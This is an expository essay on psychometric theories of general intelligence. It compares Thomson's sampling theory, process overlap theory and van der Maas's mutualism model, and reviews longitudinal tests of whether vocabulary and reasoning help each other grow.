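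*Cosma Shalizi on the statistical myth called 'g'* (2007), a blog post, recommended the essay as a demolition of *g*. But a critic quoted in *Intelligence Tests* (2013), an online discussion, thought readers loved the essay's reassuring conclusions rather than its arguments.

Some replies accept the simulation but deny that it makes *g* unreal. The British psychologist Cyril Burt had already made this argument against Thomson in 1940. He wrote that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel, even if we insist that it consists of innumerable grains. Stucchio's *P, a statistical myth* applies Shalizi's reasoning to a steel vessel full of gas, fitted with pistons of different sizes. The forces on the pistons rise and fall together because they all depend on the pressure. Pressure is still considered real, even though it results from the motion of a huge number of molecules.

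Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects to the idea that chance alone produces the general factor. Thomson assumed that every component could contribute to any test, and that each test has a fixed richness, meaning the share of components it uses. Tredoux argues that such components are already small pieces of general ability, so the theory divides *g* into parts without explaining it. Thomson once described *g* as, as it were, the whole mind, which gives this argument some support.

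These replies show that a total can be real and useful even if its parts are independent. But pressure differs from Thomson's total. Gas pumped into a vessel spreads throughout it and raises the force on every piston in proportion to its size, whereas strengthening some of Thomson's components does not strengthen the others. Suppose lessons strengthen 100 of the 600 components behind an arithmetic test, chosen at random. If a vocabulary test uses 40 percent of all components, it will use about 40 of those 100, and its scores will rise by about half as much as the arithmetic scores, measured in standard deviations. If the lessons strengthened only components that the vocabulary test does not use, vocabulary scores would not change.

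Shalizi's argument is a reason not to infer causal *g* from a dominant factor, but it doesn't count against psychometric *g*. His simulation also cannot show that real minds are built from thousands of independent abilities. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of his notes, tentatively suggests a possible test. If a few factors determined people's expected scores on many tests, only certain combinations of expected scores could occur, whereas thousands of abilities would allow any combination. Researchers would have to test people repeatedly to average out luck, and a defender of *g* could still attribute the extra combinations to abilities specific to each test.

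### The objections of Jensen and Eysenck

Correlations fit both theories, so Jensen and Eysenck looked for other evidence against sampling. Van der Maas and colleagues repeated these objections in 2006 when they argued for mutualism, which does not require tests to share components.

If a test's loading depends on how many components it uses, narrow tests should have low loadings. In Thorndike's data, however, a test of how quickly people discriminated between signals had an average loading of 0.58, the second highest among the air-crew selection tests and above reading comprehension, general information and arithmetic reasoning. Eysenck thought one could hardly argue that such a simple test used more components than those did, and considered the result fairly decisive against the components explanation.

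The objection assumes that we can judge how many components a test uses by looking at it. Nobody has a way of counting them, and a task that looks simple may involve much of the brain. But if a high loading is the only sign that a test uses many components, no loading could count as evidence against the theory. Eysenck's paper also reports a finding that fits Thomson's theory. Across eight reaction-time tests, how long people took on a test correlated 0.95 with how closely its times were related to IQ. We would expect this if slower tests used more components, but the pattern did not hold in another set of reaction-time tasks.

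Another objection is that the correlations between tests don't match how much the tests seem to overlap. Tests of visual scanning and memory scanning, which seem unrelated, correlate highly, while forward and backward digit span correlate only modestly. Here again, the critics judge overlap by appearances. Repeating digits backwards requires a person to rearrange them as well as remember them, so the two digit tasks may have less in common than their names suggest.

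The effects of brain damage are harder to reconcile with Thomson's model. Some injuries impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and others do the reverse. If the components of every test were scattered at random through the brain, an injury should instead lower all abilities a little. Thomson's later pools would allow for this pattern if the components in a pool lay close together, but the model would then depend less on random sampling. Kovacs and Conway cite the same injuries as evidence against the idea that people solve verbal and spatial problems with one general ability. The injuries are easier to reconcile with Jensen's version of the common-cause explanation, since a mind can have a general speed as well as separate parts that an injury can damage.

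Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the theory and extended it to data with several factors. They concluded that no statistical method can tell it apart from Spearman's. A 2013 sequel, *Measuring mental capacity*, shows how to fit the model to test scores and argues that existing biological evidence does not favour Spearman's theory either. The two theories still imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, add that the facts behind the three objections may not be robust, and that some overlap seems inevitable because nobody can build a test that measures only one thing.

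Thomson regarded *g* as one possible explanation among others and never claimed to have refuted Spearman. He ended his 1947 obituary of Spearman by writing that there probably was a general factor of intelligence.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's overlap but drop random selection. In their theory, each test uses some processes specific to its domain, such as verbal or spatial processing, and some executive processes, which direct attention and control behaviour. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting but wrong response. Tests in every domain use executive processes, so tests share these far more than they share domain-specific processes. There are several distinct executive processes, and no single one has to be involved in every test.

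One of their examples asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 8 and offers the answers 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people first think of doubling, but that gives 16, which is not among the choices. They have to drop that rule and find another, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Test-makers usually classify this as a numerical item, but someone who can do the arithmetic may still fail it by sticking to the first rule.

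The theory also departs from Thomson in how the processes combine. Thomson added his components together, so a strength in one could make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this only within a domain. There, their model adds up how far the person's processes exceed the difficulty of the item, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum into a probability of passing. Across domains, it multiplies the probabilities:

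chance of a correct answer = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the spatial part × …

Suppose that Ana has a 90 percent chance of passing the spatial part of an item and Bo has a 50 percent chance. If both have a 90 percent chance of passing the executive part, Ana will answer correctly 81 percent of the time and Bo 45 percent, a gap of 36 points. If both have only a 30 percent chance on the executive part, the figures are 27 and 15 percent, a gap of 12 points. Weak executive processes act as a bottleneck that reduces the effect of spatial ability on scores.

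Experiments by the psychologist John Duncan suggest what such a bottleneck might look like. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters from one stream. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which stream to follow from then on. Some people regularly ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction afterwards. Almost no one with an above-average score on a test of fluid reasoning did this, but almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average did. When the experimenters pointed out the error after each trial, the people who had ignored the sign performed normally.

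Unlike simple sampling, the bottleneck implies that tests should correlate more strongly among people with weaker executive processes, because failures of control affect their scores in every domain. Spearman had already reported in 1927 that *g* explains more of the variance at lower levels of ability. Kovacs and Conway predict the same pattern for working-memory tests, and a weaker one for simple memory tests. Thomson's theory implies that a test's loading should rise with the total amount of the brain the test engages, whereas theirs implies that it should depend on how much the test engages particular regions, mainly in the prefrontal cortex.

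Deary and colleagues studied 681 people in the Lothian cohort, whose average age was about 73. They estimated that the general factor explained 52.7 percent of the variance in test scores among those whose frontal lobes had shrunk most and 29.1 percent among those whose frontal lobes had shrunk least. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, and anyone who expects *g* to explain more at lower levels of ability would predict it too.

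The other result went against the theory. Kovacs and Conway had argued that fluid reasoning depends on identifiable frontal and parietal regions, whereas *g* has no consistent location. Deary and colleagues measured *g* with one group of tests and fluid reasoning with another. The two factors correlated at 0.98 and had almost identical relations to the sizes of different frontal and parietal regions.

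If process overlap theory is right, *g* is a result of the correlations between abilities rather than their cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities and warn that a general factor can create an illusion of explanation.

Deary and colleagues reply that executive processes may not explain much either. Researchers infer these processes largely from performance on tests much like those that produce *g*, so calling the shared part "executive" could just rename it. Kovacs and Conway accept that white matter and mutualism may also contribute to the positive manifold. But they never say how much of *g* should come from process overlap and how much from these other sources, as Deary and colleagues complain.

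## The mutualism model: abilities that help one another grow

A better short-term memory helps a child develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies help the child use that memory more efficiently. Language and thinking may help each other in a similar way. Explanations of correlated test scores based on a common cause or overlapping components leave out this mutual help. Van der Maas and colleagues argued in 2006 that mutual help could produce a positive manifold by itself, even if abilities started out unrelated and every test measured only one.

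Van der Maas and colleagues took the mathematics from ecology, where mutualism means a relationship that benefits both species. Ecologists often model a lake with Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each population grows towards a limit but also depends on the others. In the best-known version, predators reduce the number of prey and prey increase the number of predators. The mutualism model replaces species with abilities and makes the effects positive. Van der Maas and colleagues admit that real lakes contain a lot of competition and would not show a simple positive manifold, so the comparison illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it.

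### The growth equation

Most abilities grow quickly in childhood and then level off. The logistic equation describes growth of this kind:

growth of *x* = *a* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *x* is the current level of an ability, *a* is its growth rate, and *K* is its capacity, the level it would reach without help. Van der Maas and colleagues think of capacities mainly as biological limits, such as the size of the brain system that an ability depends on. In their simulations, an ability typically starts at 0.05, with *a* = 6 and *K* = 3, in arbitrary units. Without help, it grows by about 0.3 per unit of time at first and by 4.5 halfway to its capacity, then slows and levels off at 3.

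The full model adds a term for the help an ability gets from the others:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The left side is the growth of ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The number *M*ᵢⱼ is the coupling from ability *j* to ability *i*, meaning the effect of the level of *j* on the later growth of *i*. Growth rates, capacities and starting levels differ from person to person, but the table of couplings, *M*, is the same for everybody. Collecting terms makes the equation easier to read:

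d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = (*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) × (*K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Each ability therefore grows towards a ceiling, which is its own capacity plus help from the other abilities. This ceiling rises as those abilities grow.

Growth stops when every ability has reached its ceiling:

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, each with a capacity of 3, and a coupling of 0.5 in each direction. Both settle at 6, because 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. In someone whose capacity for vocabulary is 4, vocabulary settles at 7.33 and reasoning at 6.67. Their reasoning ends up above average even though their capacity for it is average. If the two capacities are unrelated across people and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.80.

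For any number of abilities, we can write the condition in matrix form as *x* = *K* + *Mx*, which gives

*x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse equals *I* + *M* + *M*² + *M*³ and so on. *M* contains direct help, *M*² contains help that passes through one other ability, and later terms contain help that passes through more. The covariances of the final levels are

Σ = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ Ψ [(*I* − *M*)⁻¹]ᵀ

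where Ψ holds the variances of the uncorrelated capacities and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. If no coupling is negative and the sum of the series is finite, the inverse contains no negative numbers, so no two abilities can correlate negatively.

### Sixteen abilities with equal couplings

The main example in the 2006 paper has 16 abilities. Their capacities are uncorrelated, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and all 240 couplings are 0.05. An average person's abilities settle at 12, because the other 15 abilities raise each one 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 9 units above its capacity of 3.

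Solving the equation for one person gives

*x*ᵢ = 4 × (the person's average capacity) + (*K*ᵢ − the person's average capacity)/1.05

Mutual help multiplies the differences between people's average capacities by four, while slightly shrinking the differences between one person's abilities. People differ little in the average of 16 unrelated capacities, but after this magnification those differences account for about half of the variance in each ability. If each capacity has a variance of 1, each ability has a variance of 1.85 and any two abilities have a covariance of 0.94, so their correlation is 0.94/1.85, or 0.51. The first principal component captures 54 percent of the variance.

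These results depend heavily on how strong the couplings are.

| Every coupling | Average final level | Correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 4.3 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.26 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 | 54% |
| 0.06 | 30 | 0.87 | 88% |
| 0.065 | 120 | 0.99 | 99% |

At 1/15, or about 0.067, each ability gets back as much help as it gives, and growth never stops. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction". A later result in ecology suggests that small random disturbances prevent such unlimited growth.

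First-component shares of 40 to 50 percent, typical of human test batteries, require couplings between about 0.045 and 0.049 in the simple model. Measurement error would change this range because it lowers the correlations between tests. The 2006 paper does not explain why human couplings would fall in such a narrow range, but it does show that they need not be equal. When van der Maas and colleagues drew them at random around an average of 0.05, so that about 5 percent were negative, the correlations varied more but the overall result was very similar. Many couplings could also be zero, provided the average stayed about the same.

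### Three simulated populations

To compare mutualism with a common cause, van der Maas and colleagues simulated three populations of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, then factor-analysed the final levels of those abilities.

In the first population, the capacities were uncorrelated and the couplings were zero. The abilities barely correlated, and a model with no factors fitted the data. In the second, the couplings were still zero, but the capacities correlated at 0.5, as they might if one biological property affected them all. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted well. The third population had uncorrelated capacities and couplings of 0.05. Its abilities also correlated at about 0.5, a single-factor model again fitted well, and the eigenvalues looked much like those of the second population.

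People in the third population can reach a high average in different ways. One person might have exceptional capacities for memory, another for language, and another might have no low capacities. Factor analysis would give all three similar scores on the general factor. If a common cause were at work, similar scores would mean that they had similar amounts of that cause.

Real test batteries also contain group factors. To reproduce them, van der Maas and colleagues divided the abilities into four groups of four, with couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between groups. Models with one, two or three factors did not fit, but a model with four correlated factors did, as did a model with a general factor above the four. If the couplings between groups are even weaker, the general factor shrinks and the abilities start to resemble separate intelligences.

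The published values produce weaker correlations than real test batteries usually show. The steady-state formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within groups and 0.13 between groups, and the first component explains only 20 percent of the variance. Increasing every coupling by half, to 0.12 within groups and 0.03 between them, raises the correlations to 0.54 and 0.40 and the first component's share to 46 percent. Mutualism can therefore produce a realistic hierarchy of abilities, although here the modeller has built the groups into the couplings.

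### Predictions about development

Growth rates and starting levels determine how well an infant does on tests, but neither appears in the formula for final levels. If both are unrelated to the capacities, infant scores should barely predict adult scores. The psychologist Nancy Bayley reported roughly this pattern in 1949, finding essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and performance at 18. In the model, later scores predict adult scores better because children with higher capacities also grow faster once growth is well under way.

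The improvement in prediction with age only weakly supports mutualism, because it also appears in the simulated population with correlated capacities and no mutual help. The pattern therefore comes from logistic growth. Tests of young children are also less reliable. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) combined 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants and found that young children's scores were only moderately stable.

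More recent evidence suggests that infant scores partly predict adult scores. *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* (2025) followed 1,098 twins in Colorado. According to HCN's *Early Infant Behavior Predicts Cognitive Ability Decades Later*, a summary for clinicians, tests at seven months predicted about 13 percent of the variance in scores at age 30 (a correlation of 0.36). The 2006 paper had said that such a correlation would be a problem for the model, but it is a problem only for the assumption that early growth is unrelated to capacity. University of Colorado Boulder's *What does baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence* (2025) reports that the infants' environment mattered more for lifelong cognition than scientists had realised. A good early environment might improve both early growth and later capacities, and then infant scores would predict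 adult scores even if abilities help one another grow.

If genes mainly affect capacities, the model also predicts that genetic differences become more important with age, because capacities have little effect on an infant's scores but determine the final levels. Twin studies do find that the heritability of intelligence rises during development. Jensen's finding that tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable is harder to explain with the model. The model reproduces it only if the genetic influences on different capacities are slightly correlated, between 0.01 and 0.09 in the simulations. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that correlated influences undermine the idea of mutualism, though correlations this small would not produce much of a positive manifold on their own.

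Mutualism should also change how strongly abilities correlate during childhood. In simulations with couplings of 0.05, the correlations strengthen over most of development and then weaken somewhat, whereas with correlated capacities and no mutual help they only strengthen. Because there was little evidence for a long period of strengthening, van der Maas and colleagues raised the couplings to 0.065, which made the general factor appear very early and then stay stable. But couplings of 0.065 imply final correlations of 0.99, far higher than in any normal test battery, so this fix does not work.

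Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested the prediction on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor, measured by omega hierarchical, strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of that increase seemed to come from giving different numbers of subtests at different ages. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism. This result counts against a slow build-up of correlations from early childhood, but the correlations could have formed before age 2.5.

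*The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) studied 4,129 Germans aged from 2 to nearly 90. According to Petrova's *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), the general factor weakened until early elementary school, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about 60. The basic model does not produce this sequence, because its general factor strengthens and weakens only once. Letting the couplings change with age might produce it, but if the model could then fit any sequence, fitting this one would give it little support.

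The German study also found weaker correlations among people of higher ability. So did Tucker-Drob (2009) in data on 6,273 people aged 4 to 101, although its evidence for changes with age was unclear. In the mutualism model, correlations can differ between ability groups while abilities are still growing. But once growth stops, each ability is a weighted sum of capacities, with the same weights for everybody. If the capacities follow bell curves, the abilities should correlate equally strongly at every level of ability, so the basic model cannot explain the difference among adults.

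### What a high loading means

If abilities affect one another, a test can load heavily on the general factor either because the ability it measures helps many others grow or because many others help it grow. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated both cases. In one simulation, the sixteenth ability had the strongest influence on the others, with couplings of 0.08, and the first had the weakest, with couplings of 0.005. In the other, they reversed the direction of the couplings, so that the sixteenth ability received the most help. The sixteenth ability had the highest loading in both simulations.

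We cannot tell from the loadings alone whether the sixteenth ability is the most influential or the most influenced, and this matters when choosing the best ability to train. If it is the most influential, the steady-state formula implies that raising its capacity lifts the other abilities about 15 times as much, in total, as raising the first ability's capacity. If it is the most influenced, raising its capacity helps the others slightly less than raising the first ability's capacity does.

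Practice may also improve performance without changing capacity. In the model, an ability pushed above its ceiling falls back, and any gains it brought to other abilities disappear too. Van der Maas and colleagues say that training processing speed or working memory may therefore fail to raise general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with *g*. They add that interventions in complex systems can have surprising effects. For example, biologists sometimes clear a cloudy lake by removing most of its fish, which in some lakes works better than reducing the fertiliser that probably made the water cloudy.

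### *g* as an index

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism or sampling theory is right, *g* is an index calculated from test scores. A model that treats *g* this way is called formative. The Dow Jones Industrial Average is a similar index, since it summarises share prices but does not cause them. In a reflective model, the factor causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings of several thermometers.

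Looking for a gene or brain area for *g* would then be as pointless as looking for an organ of health. Narrower abilities such as working memory might still have identifiable causes in the brain. The best set of tests would be the one that best predicts what the user cares about. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom suggest that an index of intelligence could even include the number of books a person owns, if the environment is part of the system of mutual help.

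The mutualism model is consistent with the finding that different batteries yield nearly the same *g*. Mutual help spreads the effects of every capacity across all the abilities, so any large sample of abilities carries much of the same information. In the example with 16 abilities, a person's average on any eight correlates at 0.89 with their average on the other eight. An index can therefore be stable across batteries without measuring a single property.

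### Networks of tests and facts

The mutualism model is one of several network models of intelligence. Researchers can also draw a network from test scores by linking two tests if their scores still correlate after accounting for all the other tests. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) compared such networks with factor models, using the Hungarian version of the Wechsler adult scale. Van der Maas and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network fitted data from a different version of the scale better than a model with *g* at the top did. These networks are compatible with mutualism but are not direct evidence for it, because when everyone takes the tests only once, researchers cannot tell from a link between two tests which ability helped the other, or whether the tests share a component.

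*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) describes another model, wired intelligence, in which the parts of the network are single facts and procedures. Each person has their own network. Each item in it is either mastered or not, and only items in the same state can be connected. For example, a child who has learned a procedure for addition has a cluster of connected problems they can solve, while a child with a faulty procedure has a cluster of connected errors.

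That rule is enough to produce positive correlations. In the simplest version, two items always match if they are connected, directly or through others, and match half the time by chance if they are not. If the probability of a connection is 20 percent, the items match in 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 60 percent of people, which gives a correlation of 0.20. If connections are more common within subjects than between them, the model also produces group factors. The model includes no general ability, and no item needs to be present in more than one test.

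Savi and colleagues also use a simple game to show how chance can create lasting differences between people. Each urn starts with one white marble, standing for a correct way of doing something, and one black marble, standing for an incorrect way. Each time we draw a marble, we put it back with another of the same colour. Some urns end up mostly white and others mostly black, although all started the same. Early accidents might likewise lead children with equal capacities to develop differently.

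Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) discuss a network model from physics in which people fall along a continuous scale when connections are weak, but nearly all end up in one of two states when connections are strong. They suggest that children may switch between two such states when they come to understand that pouring a liquid into a narrower glass does not change its amount. If so, one dimension could be the wrong description of some abilities, because children would differ mainly in whether they had made the switch.

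Savi and colleagues concede that mutualism and wired intelligence, in their current form, both describe minds that have already reached a stable state, and that neither fully explains how the network itself grows. In the 2006 model, for example, all 16 abilities exist from the start, and the couplings between them normally stay fixed.

### Too many couplings, or sampling theory again?

Sixteen abilities have 240 possible couplings but only 120 correlations, so a researcher who estimated every coupling could explain almost any data. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the couplings can follow a simple pattern, as in the model where they take one value within groups of abilities and another between groups. Experiments could also settle some couplings in advance. If improving short-term memory improves arithmetic, that coupling must be positive. They add that a common cause nobody can identify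 does not simplify much either. These replies are reasonable, but the model is simple only when the couplings follow a pattern chosen for convenience, and they concede that equal couplings may not be very plausible. The best reply is probably that if abilities do help one another, a theory cannot leave this out for the sake of simplicity.

Another objection is that mutualism is just sampling theory restated. The two are mathematically similar, because every final level in the example is a weighted sum of the same 16 capacities, much as Thomson's test scores are sums of overlapping components. But under sampling theory, perfectly pure tests would not correlate, whereas under mutualism, purer tests would show the correlations more clearly, since the abilities themselves have become correlated during development.

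Van der Maas and colleagues also think that mutualism avoids the main objections to sampling. Processing speed may help children learn to reason, so a simple speed test can load highly on *g* even if adults barely use speed when they solve reasoning problems. Similarly, brain damage can impair one ability and spare another that correlates with it, because the abilities correlate as a result of having developed together.

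The equation does not fully support this account of brain damage, because abilities in it depend on one another's help throughout life. If an injury permanently removed one of the 16 abilities, the ceilings of the other 15 would fall, and their average would drop from 12 to 10. That drop is nearly three times the standard deviation between people, so the injury would eventually cause a severe general impairment. To explain damage confined to a single ability, the model would need couplings that help abilities grow but are not needed to maintain them afterward.

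In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues combined several explanations for why abilities are correlated: abilities help one another, some are more central than others, tests sample more than one ability, and the environment amplifies early advantages. A child who is good at basketball, for example, gets better coaching and improves further. The combined theory is more realistic than any single mechanism but harder to refute.

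### Telling mutualism from a common cause

With equal couplings, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In the main example, each loading would be 0.71, the square root of 0.51. No statistical analysis of scores from a single occasion could distinguish the two models, however many people took the tests. Other versions of the mutualism model, such as one in which the helpful relations form a circle, are not equivalent to any factor model.

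According to the 2006 paper, the best way to falsify mutualism is to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Fluid reasoning came close in the Lothian cohort, but it is itself a factor extracted from complicated tests, so the finding does not identify a single underlying property.

A deeper problem is that the test could reject mutualism even when it is true. When all couplings are equal, a person's average final level is exactly proportional to their average capacity, so a brain measure that added up the 16 capacities would correlate perfectly with the average score. To refute the model, the measure would have to reflect a single property rather than a total of unrelated ones. The 2017 version weakens the test further by allowing a central ability, such as working memory, to correlate with *g* at close to one.

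Interventions and repeated measurements are more promising. If vocabulary and reasoning correlate only because of a common cause, teaching vocabulary should leave reasoning unchanged, whereas mutualism predicts that a lasting improvement in one will raise the other. Psychologists can also follow children for several years and check whether those who start with larger vocabularies later gain more in reasoning.

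## Tests of mutualism in children and adults

Psychologists who test mutualism by following the same people over time often use a latent change score model. It treats the gain between two occasions as a variable of its own, so that researchers can ask what predicts it. For reasoning, the model is

gain in reasoning = constant + *β* × first reasoning score + *γ* × first vocabulary score + everything else

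The self-feedback, *β*, is the effect of a person's starting level on their later gain in the same ability. It is usually negative, because people who start high tend to gain less. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning is *γ*. A second equation models gains in vocabulary in the same way. When researchers give only one test of each ability, the "latent" gain is the second score minus the first.

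Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) used this method to compare three theories in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. In their version of *g* theory, both test scores reflect a person's *g* on each occasion, and the abilities improve together because *g* rises, not because either affects the other. Raymond Cattell's investment theory holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so the model has a coupling from reasoning to vocabulary but none in the other direction. The mutualism model has both couplings.

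### Vocabulary and reasoning from 14 to 25

The 2017 study tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. The mutualism model fitted best, with a chi-square (a measure of the mismatch between a model and the data) of 0.1, compared with 26.3 for investment theory and 30.1 for *g* theory. It has one more adjustable parameter than the others, but it still scored much better on measures that penalise complexity.

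Both couplings were positive but modest. The standardised coupling was 0.203 from vocabulary to gains in reasoning and 0.144 from reasoning to gains in vocabulary, which correspond to about 4 and 2 percent of the variance in gains.

The size of the mutualism model's lead over the *g* model depended on how the researchers handled age. In the original *g* model, age affected scores only through *g*. When Kievit and colleagues also let age affect the two test scores directly, the mutualism model's lead on one of the penalised measures, the Bayesian information criterion, fell from 29 points to 7. Statisticians usually still count a 7-point lead as strong evidence, but it is much weaker than a 29-point lead. The *g* model was also very simple, because it included only two tests.

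There was also little growth to explain. The average reasoning score rose from 29.0 to 29.6 and the average vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0, both gains of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Some of that may have come from having taken the tests before. Kievit and colleagues therefore predicted that coupling would be stronger, and self-feedback weaker, in younger children, whose abilities are growing faster.

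Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested the prediction on 227 children, with three yearly assessments between the ages of about six and eight. They received the data only after a journal had accepted the earlier paper, so the data could not have influenced the prediction. The mutualism model again fit the data best, and the couplings were larger than in the earlier paper.

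| Standardised effect | Ages 14 to 25 | Ages 6 to 8, first year | Ages 6 to 8, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary on gains in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning on gains in vocabulary | 0.14–0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning on its own gains | −0.60 | −0.27 | −0.39 |

The increase in the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was statistically significant in both years, but the increase in the coupling from reasoning to vocabulary was not. Kievit and colleagues also checked whether their method was biased towards the more complex model. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which *g* alone drove development, and their method selected the *g* model in 999 of them.

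### Regression to the mean

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate in latent change*, argue that the 2017 results could have appeared even if neither ability had helped the other. Suppose a professional darts player who averages 26 points and a beginner who averages 16 both score 15 in one round. The professional will probably improve far more in the next round, although neither has become better at darts. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more typical one.

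Luck also affects test scores. If two people get the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person is probably the better reasoner, because the two abilities correlate, and was probably less lucky on the reasoning test. We should expect them to score higher next time. A latent change score model compares people with the same first score, so it will wrongly attribute this gain to vocabulary.

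A worked example shows that the effect can be as large as the one in the study. Suppose that nobody's reasoning changes, that scores on the reasoning test correlate at 0.9 with true reasoning, and that vocabulary correlates at 0.5 with true reasoning. Vocabulary then correlates at 0.45 with the reasoning score on either occasion, and the two reasoning scores correlate at 0.81. Among people with the same first reasoning score, the effect of vocabulary on the second score is

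(0.45 − 0.45 × 0.81) / (1 − 0.45²) = 0.107

The gains here are due entirely to chance and have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.81) = 0.62. Dividing 0.107 by 0.62 gives a standardised coupling of 0.17, which is between the two couplings that Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017.

Sorjonen and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with many different correlations and found false couplings in most of them. Using several tests of each ability did not help, because a bad day lowers all of a person's scores. The false effect disappeared when they stopped holding the first score constant. When they reanalysed the 2017 data in the same way, the effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning fell from 0.203 to −0.022. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning only when compared with people who had the same first reasoning score.

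That doesn't settle the matter, because mutualism predicts the comparison that Sorjonen and colleagues dropped. In the mutualism equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its ceiling. People with large vocabularies tend to reason well already, so they have less room to improve, which could hide the help they get from vocabulary. The figures are consistent with this. Vocabulary and reasoning correlated at 0.374 on the first occasion, and the self-feedback was −0.602. The indirect effect of already being good at reasoning was therefore 0.374 × −0.602 = −0.225, which nearly cancels the coupling of 0.203.

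The dispute is therefore about what the self-feedback represents. The coupling could be real if people with high scores gained less because they were near their ceilings, but it is probably an artefact if they gained less because luck had raised their first scores. Kievit and colleagues had said in 2017 that self-feedback probably reflects both. Data from two occasions, with one test of each ability, cannot separate the two explanations.

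When the analysis is run backwards in time, a real effect should change sign, whereas an artefact of luck should stay the same, as it did in the simulations. The sign of a real effect should change because a person who gained points going forwards loses them going backwards. In the real data, the effect of vocabulary stayed positive but fell to 0.085 and was no longer statistically significant. This result doesn't fit a real effect, and it doesn't quite fit a pure artefact either.

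The educational psychologists Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues (2026) replied in *On Model Interpretability and Time-Reversal Testing in Analyses of Reciprocal Effects*, part of a separate debate with Sorjonen about whether pupils' confidence in their abilities and their achievement reinforce each other. They point out that the simulated people in the 2023 paper had one fixed level of ability, and that their two scores differed only by random noise. They argue that such data contain no process of change, so they cannot show that a model of change is biased. They add that leaving out self-feedback mixes the effect of a person's earlier level with the effect of the other ability.

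The second point is good, for the reason given above. The first is weaker, because data without any effects are a sensible place to start when testing whether a method finds effects that do not exist.

The 2019 data offer better evidence for mutualism. Kievit and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates each child's starting level and rate of growth from all three occasions. The starting level in one ability predicted the rate of growth in the other, with standardised effects of 0.43 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.51 from reasoning to vocabulary. This model does not hold the first score in the same ability constant, and Sorjonen and colleagues accept that it should be less vulnerable to regression to the mean. They also say that their criticism does not refute mutualism itself. Still, something else, such as a stimulating home, could both give a child a large vocabulary at six and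 speed up the growth of reasoning afterwards.

A similar dispute followed a 2026 study by Ren and co-workers, who tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times. They concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to connect pieces of information, reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin could not obtain the data, so in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) they simulated data with the same correlations. This should give much the same results, because the estimates in such models depend only on the correlations.

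They fitted five models, all of which matched the data very well:

- Ren's model, which separates each child's stable level from temporary ups and downs, showed that associative learning raised later fluid intelligence (0.29). The effect in the other direction was not significant.
- Two versions of this model that ran backwards in time implied that each ability reduced later gains in the other.
- A latent change score model without self-feedback showed no effect in either direction.
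- A model with no effects between the abilities also fitted. In it, the scores correlated because of stable differences between children and because of good and bad days that affected both tests.

The same objection applies to the latent change score model, since it leaves out self-feedback. But the last model is a serious problem for inferring from repeated testing alone that abilities help each other. If a model without such help fits as well as one with it, a good fit is weak evidence that the help exists.

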